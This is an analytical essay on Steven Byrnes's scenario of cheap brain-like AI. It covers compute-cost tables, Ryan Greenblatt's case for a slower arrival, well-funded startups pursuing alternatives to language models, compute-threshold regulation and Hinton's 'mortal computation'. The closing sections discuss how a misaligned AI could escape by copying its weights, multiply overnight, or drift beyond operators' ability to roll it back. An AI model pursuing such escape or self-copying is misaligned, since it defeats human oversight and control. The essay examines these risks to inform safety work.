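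That price may be somewhat low. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so one chip would take about 24 years. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost around $420,000.

Uncertainty about how much compute it takes to match the brain matters far more than the price of chips. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. The last column uses the 2026 price of $140,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations.

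| Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $5,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | $140,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $470,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $47 million |

Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations is near the bottom of this range, and that much compute would cost about $9,000. The figure doesn't quite fit his statement that one gaming card might take many months, because a card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would take over six years. But he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, which would take about two months at the speed assumed above.

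These figures cover one successful run. They leave out the failed experiments before it and the evolution that took hundreds of millions of years to produce the algorithm and drives a baby starts with. Another commenter asks why the estimate should count one lifetime rather than something closer to evolution's total. The reply is that evolution was extremely wasteful, so both deserve some weight.

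A large company could afford even the highest figure in the table. But a hobbyist could afford a $5,000 run, while a $47 million run would probably limit the field to a few hundred organisations.

### Why it might arrive more slowly

Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs on this scale are rare in fields where people can make a lot of money, because someone usually finds a weaker version first. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025, but none of these came from a field where companies had spent billions of dollars looking for a breakthrough. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that has a million-dollar prize and has been unsolved for over 150 years. This example shows that a problem can resist a lot of effort, but not that its solution will be simple.

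Another objection is that most progress comes from scale. A commenter points to RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based, alternatives to the transformer (the network design behind most language models) that have matched it without greatly surpassing it. This is good evidence that changing the network design gains little. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, because these designs still learn mainly by predicting text with backpropagation, and that shared method may be the bottleneck.

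The brain may also depend on a lot of inherited detail. One commenter imagines that it relies on 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful by itself. Engineers who had found only some of them should therefore already have a working but limited AI. Byrnes answers that such an AI wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would do the same things better. Another commenter compares the problem to copying a modern steam engine one part at a time. Inventors developed the engine gradually, but the copy may not move until the last part is in place.

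Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed case for a slower arrival. He accepts that a brain-like algorithm may have a simple core, but says that language models also have one, which would fit in a 30-page guide yet took years of research to develop. He expects the first brain-like systems to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts, so developers would run them on large clusters. He thinks someone would have a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

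He also uses AlphaZero to argue against Byrnes. He estimates from the training records of a closely related Go program that reaching a level far beyond the best human player takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching a skilled human level. If the same ratio applied to a brain-like AI that reached a skilled level for $140,000, a superhuman one would cost between $4 million and $42 million.

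Byrnes suggests that language models are like the older Go programs, which played fairly well for years before AlphaGo's method overtook them. Greenblatt replies that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then beat the best people over a year or two using vast computing resources, rather than through a secret project in a basement.

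Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Developers rarely wait for the most efficient version of a method when they can get results sooner with more chips, and companies already own the chips. Byrnes is right that progress could still speed up later after a slower start, since each improvement in efficiency would let more groups take part.

Early versions might also learn badly in public, and one commenter hopes that watching a clumsy system improve would make people take the danger seriously. But Byrnes expects the developers to keep improving the system rather than release it, so perhaps only a few researchers would see it learning.

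### Whether language models will get there first

Byrnes's scenario begins in a world much like today's, so it can't happen as described if language models transform the world first. In 2025 he was confident that language models would never reach superintelligence. He expected them to help researchers find the brain's algorithm only in the way that search engines and software libraries do.

Programming is a large part of AI research, and language models have become much better at it. In his early 2026 interview with Byrnes, Liron Shapira described agents finishing jobs in half an hour that would have taken him a weekend. He also cited METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best result then was around 14 hours. In May 2026, METR put a newer model at 16 hours or more, the limit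 of what its tasks could reliably measure.

Byrnes admitted that the models can do more than he would have guessed beforehand. He has also stopped saying that they will "plateau". He now says that they will never match the brain in some respects, and that they struggle more the further a problem is from their training data. This newer claim is harder to test, because the models could keep improving for years without contradicting it.

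METR's results don't settle the question either. An agent may complete a programming task that takes a person two days without having good ideas about what to program. A more direct test would be to give agents a research budget and ask them for a learning algorithm that needs a hundredth of the usual data. If they succeeded, people wouldn't have to reverse-engineer the brain to get a more efficient learner.

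Who discovers the algorithm could make a big difference to safety, though Byrnes isn't sure he would care, since everyone would have to deal with the new kind of AI either way. If a large company's language models found the algorithm, that company would probably have it first, along with capable AIs to help test it. Fewer groups would be involved at the start, although the discovery might come years earlier.

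If language models stall, one commenter sees no strong reason to expect a replacement within 5 or 10 years, given how long neuroscientists have studied the brain. Another puts the chance of human-level AI over the next decade at around 20% even then, partly because experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable.

### Companies looking for another way

Investors are already funding alternatives to current deep learning. Flourish, founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, plans to learn directly from the brain by studying columns of neurons in the cortex with electron microscopes. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, puts the company's valuation at $2.5 billion. Flourish hopes for a breakthrough within five years, and before then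 it wants to run a continually learning model on consumer devices.

Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish is aiming for 20 to 50 watts, about as much power as a laptop uses. Flourish had not demonstrated a working model while it was raising money, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. SiliconANGLE and The Next Web both describe its plans to save energy, but neither mentions a plan for safety.

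Regulators would find it very hard to monitor an AI that learns continuously on devices people own. But Flourish might still need a data centre to train the model, even if running it takes little power.

David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has more money and a different method. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment ever. Four of the six cofounders it later added had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind.

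Huang and Lin, writing for one of Ineffable's investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company's system will use "No pre-training. No imitation." It is meant to discover everything from the consequences of its own actions. Silver envisions agents that adapt continuously over months or years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. If Byrnes is right about imitation, Ineffable is leaving out the main thing that makes language models comparatively safe.

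On safety, *The Superlearner*, a statement by Index Ventures, another investor, quotes Silver as saying that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity", but gives no method for achieving that aim. Silver's earlier paper with Richard Sutton did propose a method, the reward that users adjust.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres, and that Nvidia is helping to design its infrastructure. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that inefficient versions will come first on large clusters. At the 2026 price above, $1.1 billion would buy nearly 8,000 lifetimes of computation. If one lifetime is enough for the right algorithm, Ineffable can afford the chips it needs but doesn't yet have the algorithm.

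*AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, names LeCun's AMI Labs among Ineffable's competitors and says that hundreds of millions or even billions are going into such companies. AMI's promise of guardrails is the most specific safety promise of the three.

Byrnes worries about how this kind of research sounds to the public. He says nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models describes the work in words associated with safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He considers most of them sincere but mistaken. A campaign against language models could help these researchers, because they can tell the campaigners that they don't like language models either.

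### What regulators could still do

Governments often decide which AI systems need attention by how much computing power they use. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A brain-like AI trained with 3 × 10²³ operations would use about 1/33 of that amount, and Byrnes's version would use 1/500. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover a great many harmless systems.

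Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where the giant data centres are and what they are running. He thinks the important research is done by people who experiment with small models and publish the results, and he doesn't expect any government to stop that. He recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions were found unconstitutional.

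He also expects rules that apply when a company releases a product to come too late, because a project with low computing costs has little need for early customers and its engineers could spend their time on obvious improvements instead. This may be true of a small group, but it is less convincing for existing companies. Flourish already plans to make consumer devices, and investors who put in a billion dollars will usually want something in return.

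If Greenblatt is right, regulators would have some time to act. The first versions would run in large data centres, where regulators could require tests before the algorithm became cheap to run. Suppose the first successful run takes 10²⁶ operations and the number needed falls tenfold each year. It would fall to the EU's threshold after one year and to Byrnes's estimate in less than four. Regulators would have to use that time to learn how to test these systems and decide who could safely have the method.

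The developers could also slow down voluntarily, but Byrnes thinks this would work only if one group had a large lead and kept its algorithm secret. Even then, he expects slowing down to gain months at best. He therefore wants researchers to prepare reward functions and secure test environments while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant.

### Hinton's case for mortal machines

Some brain-like machines would be much harder to spread because what they learned would depend on their particular hardware. A digital computer keeps a program separate from the machine that runs it, so the same weights give the same results on any suitable chip. In a 2022 paper on learning without backpropagation, Geoffrey Hinton considered giving up that separation to save energy. An analogue machine could compute with the physical properties of its own components, which would differ slightly from one machine to the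 next, and learn to use those differences.

Its weights would then be useless in another machine. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because what the machine has learned is lost when its hardware fails. A physicist likewise can't copy the strengths of her synapses into a student's brain, so she has to teach him through words and examples.

Digital systems can share what they learn directly. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different data, then average the changes to their weights so that every copy benefits from all the training. A sentence from one person to another might carry around a hundred bits of information, while a trillion 16-bit weights contain 16 trillion bits. This advantage over brains was one of Hinton's main reasons for beginning to warn publicly about AI in 2023.

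A mortal machine would therefore be less dangerous in some ways even if its goals were just as bad. It couldn't escape by sending its weights to another computer, and a thief would have to steal the hardware. Nobody could make a million copies of a capable machine overnight either, because each new one would need its own training.

Operators also couldn't restore an earlier version of a machine whose goals had drifted, or study a copy while the original kept working. Test results from one machine would apply less reliably to others, since each would have learned separately on slightly different hardware.

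Byrnes's brain-like AI would lack this protection, because it is ordinary software that learns as a brain does. Its weights would be numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone with access could copy them. Byrnes lists cloning, and merging what the clones have learned, among the ways it would surpass people. Flourish also plans to design algorithms for existing and future chips rather than build special hardware.

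Merging copies might be harder if the system never stops learning. Averaging works best when the copies are still similar, and two copies that spent a year running different companies might form incompatible concepts. They could avoid this by combining their changes every few minutes, as long as they stayed in contact. Copying the whole system would be easy in either case, and each copy would start with everything the original had learned, including any bad goals.
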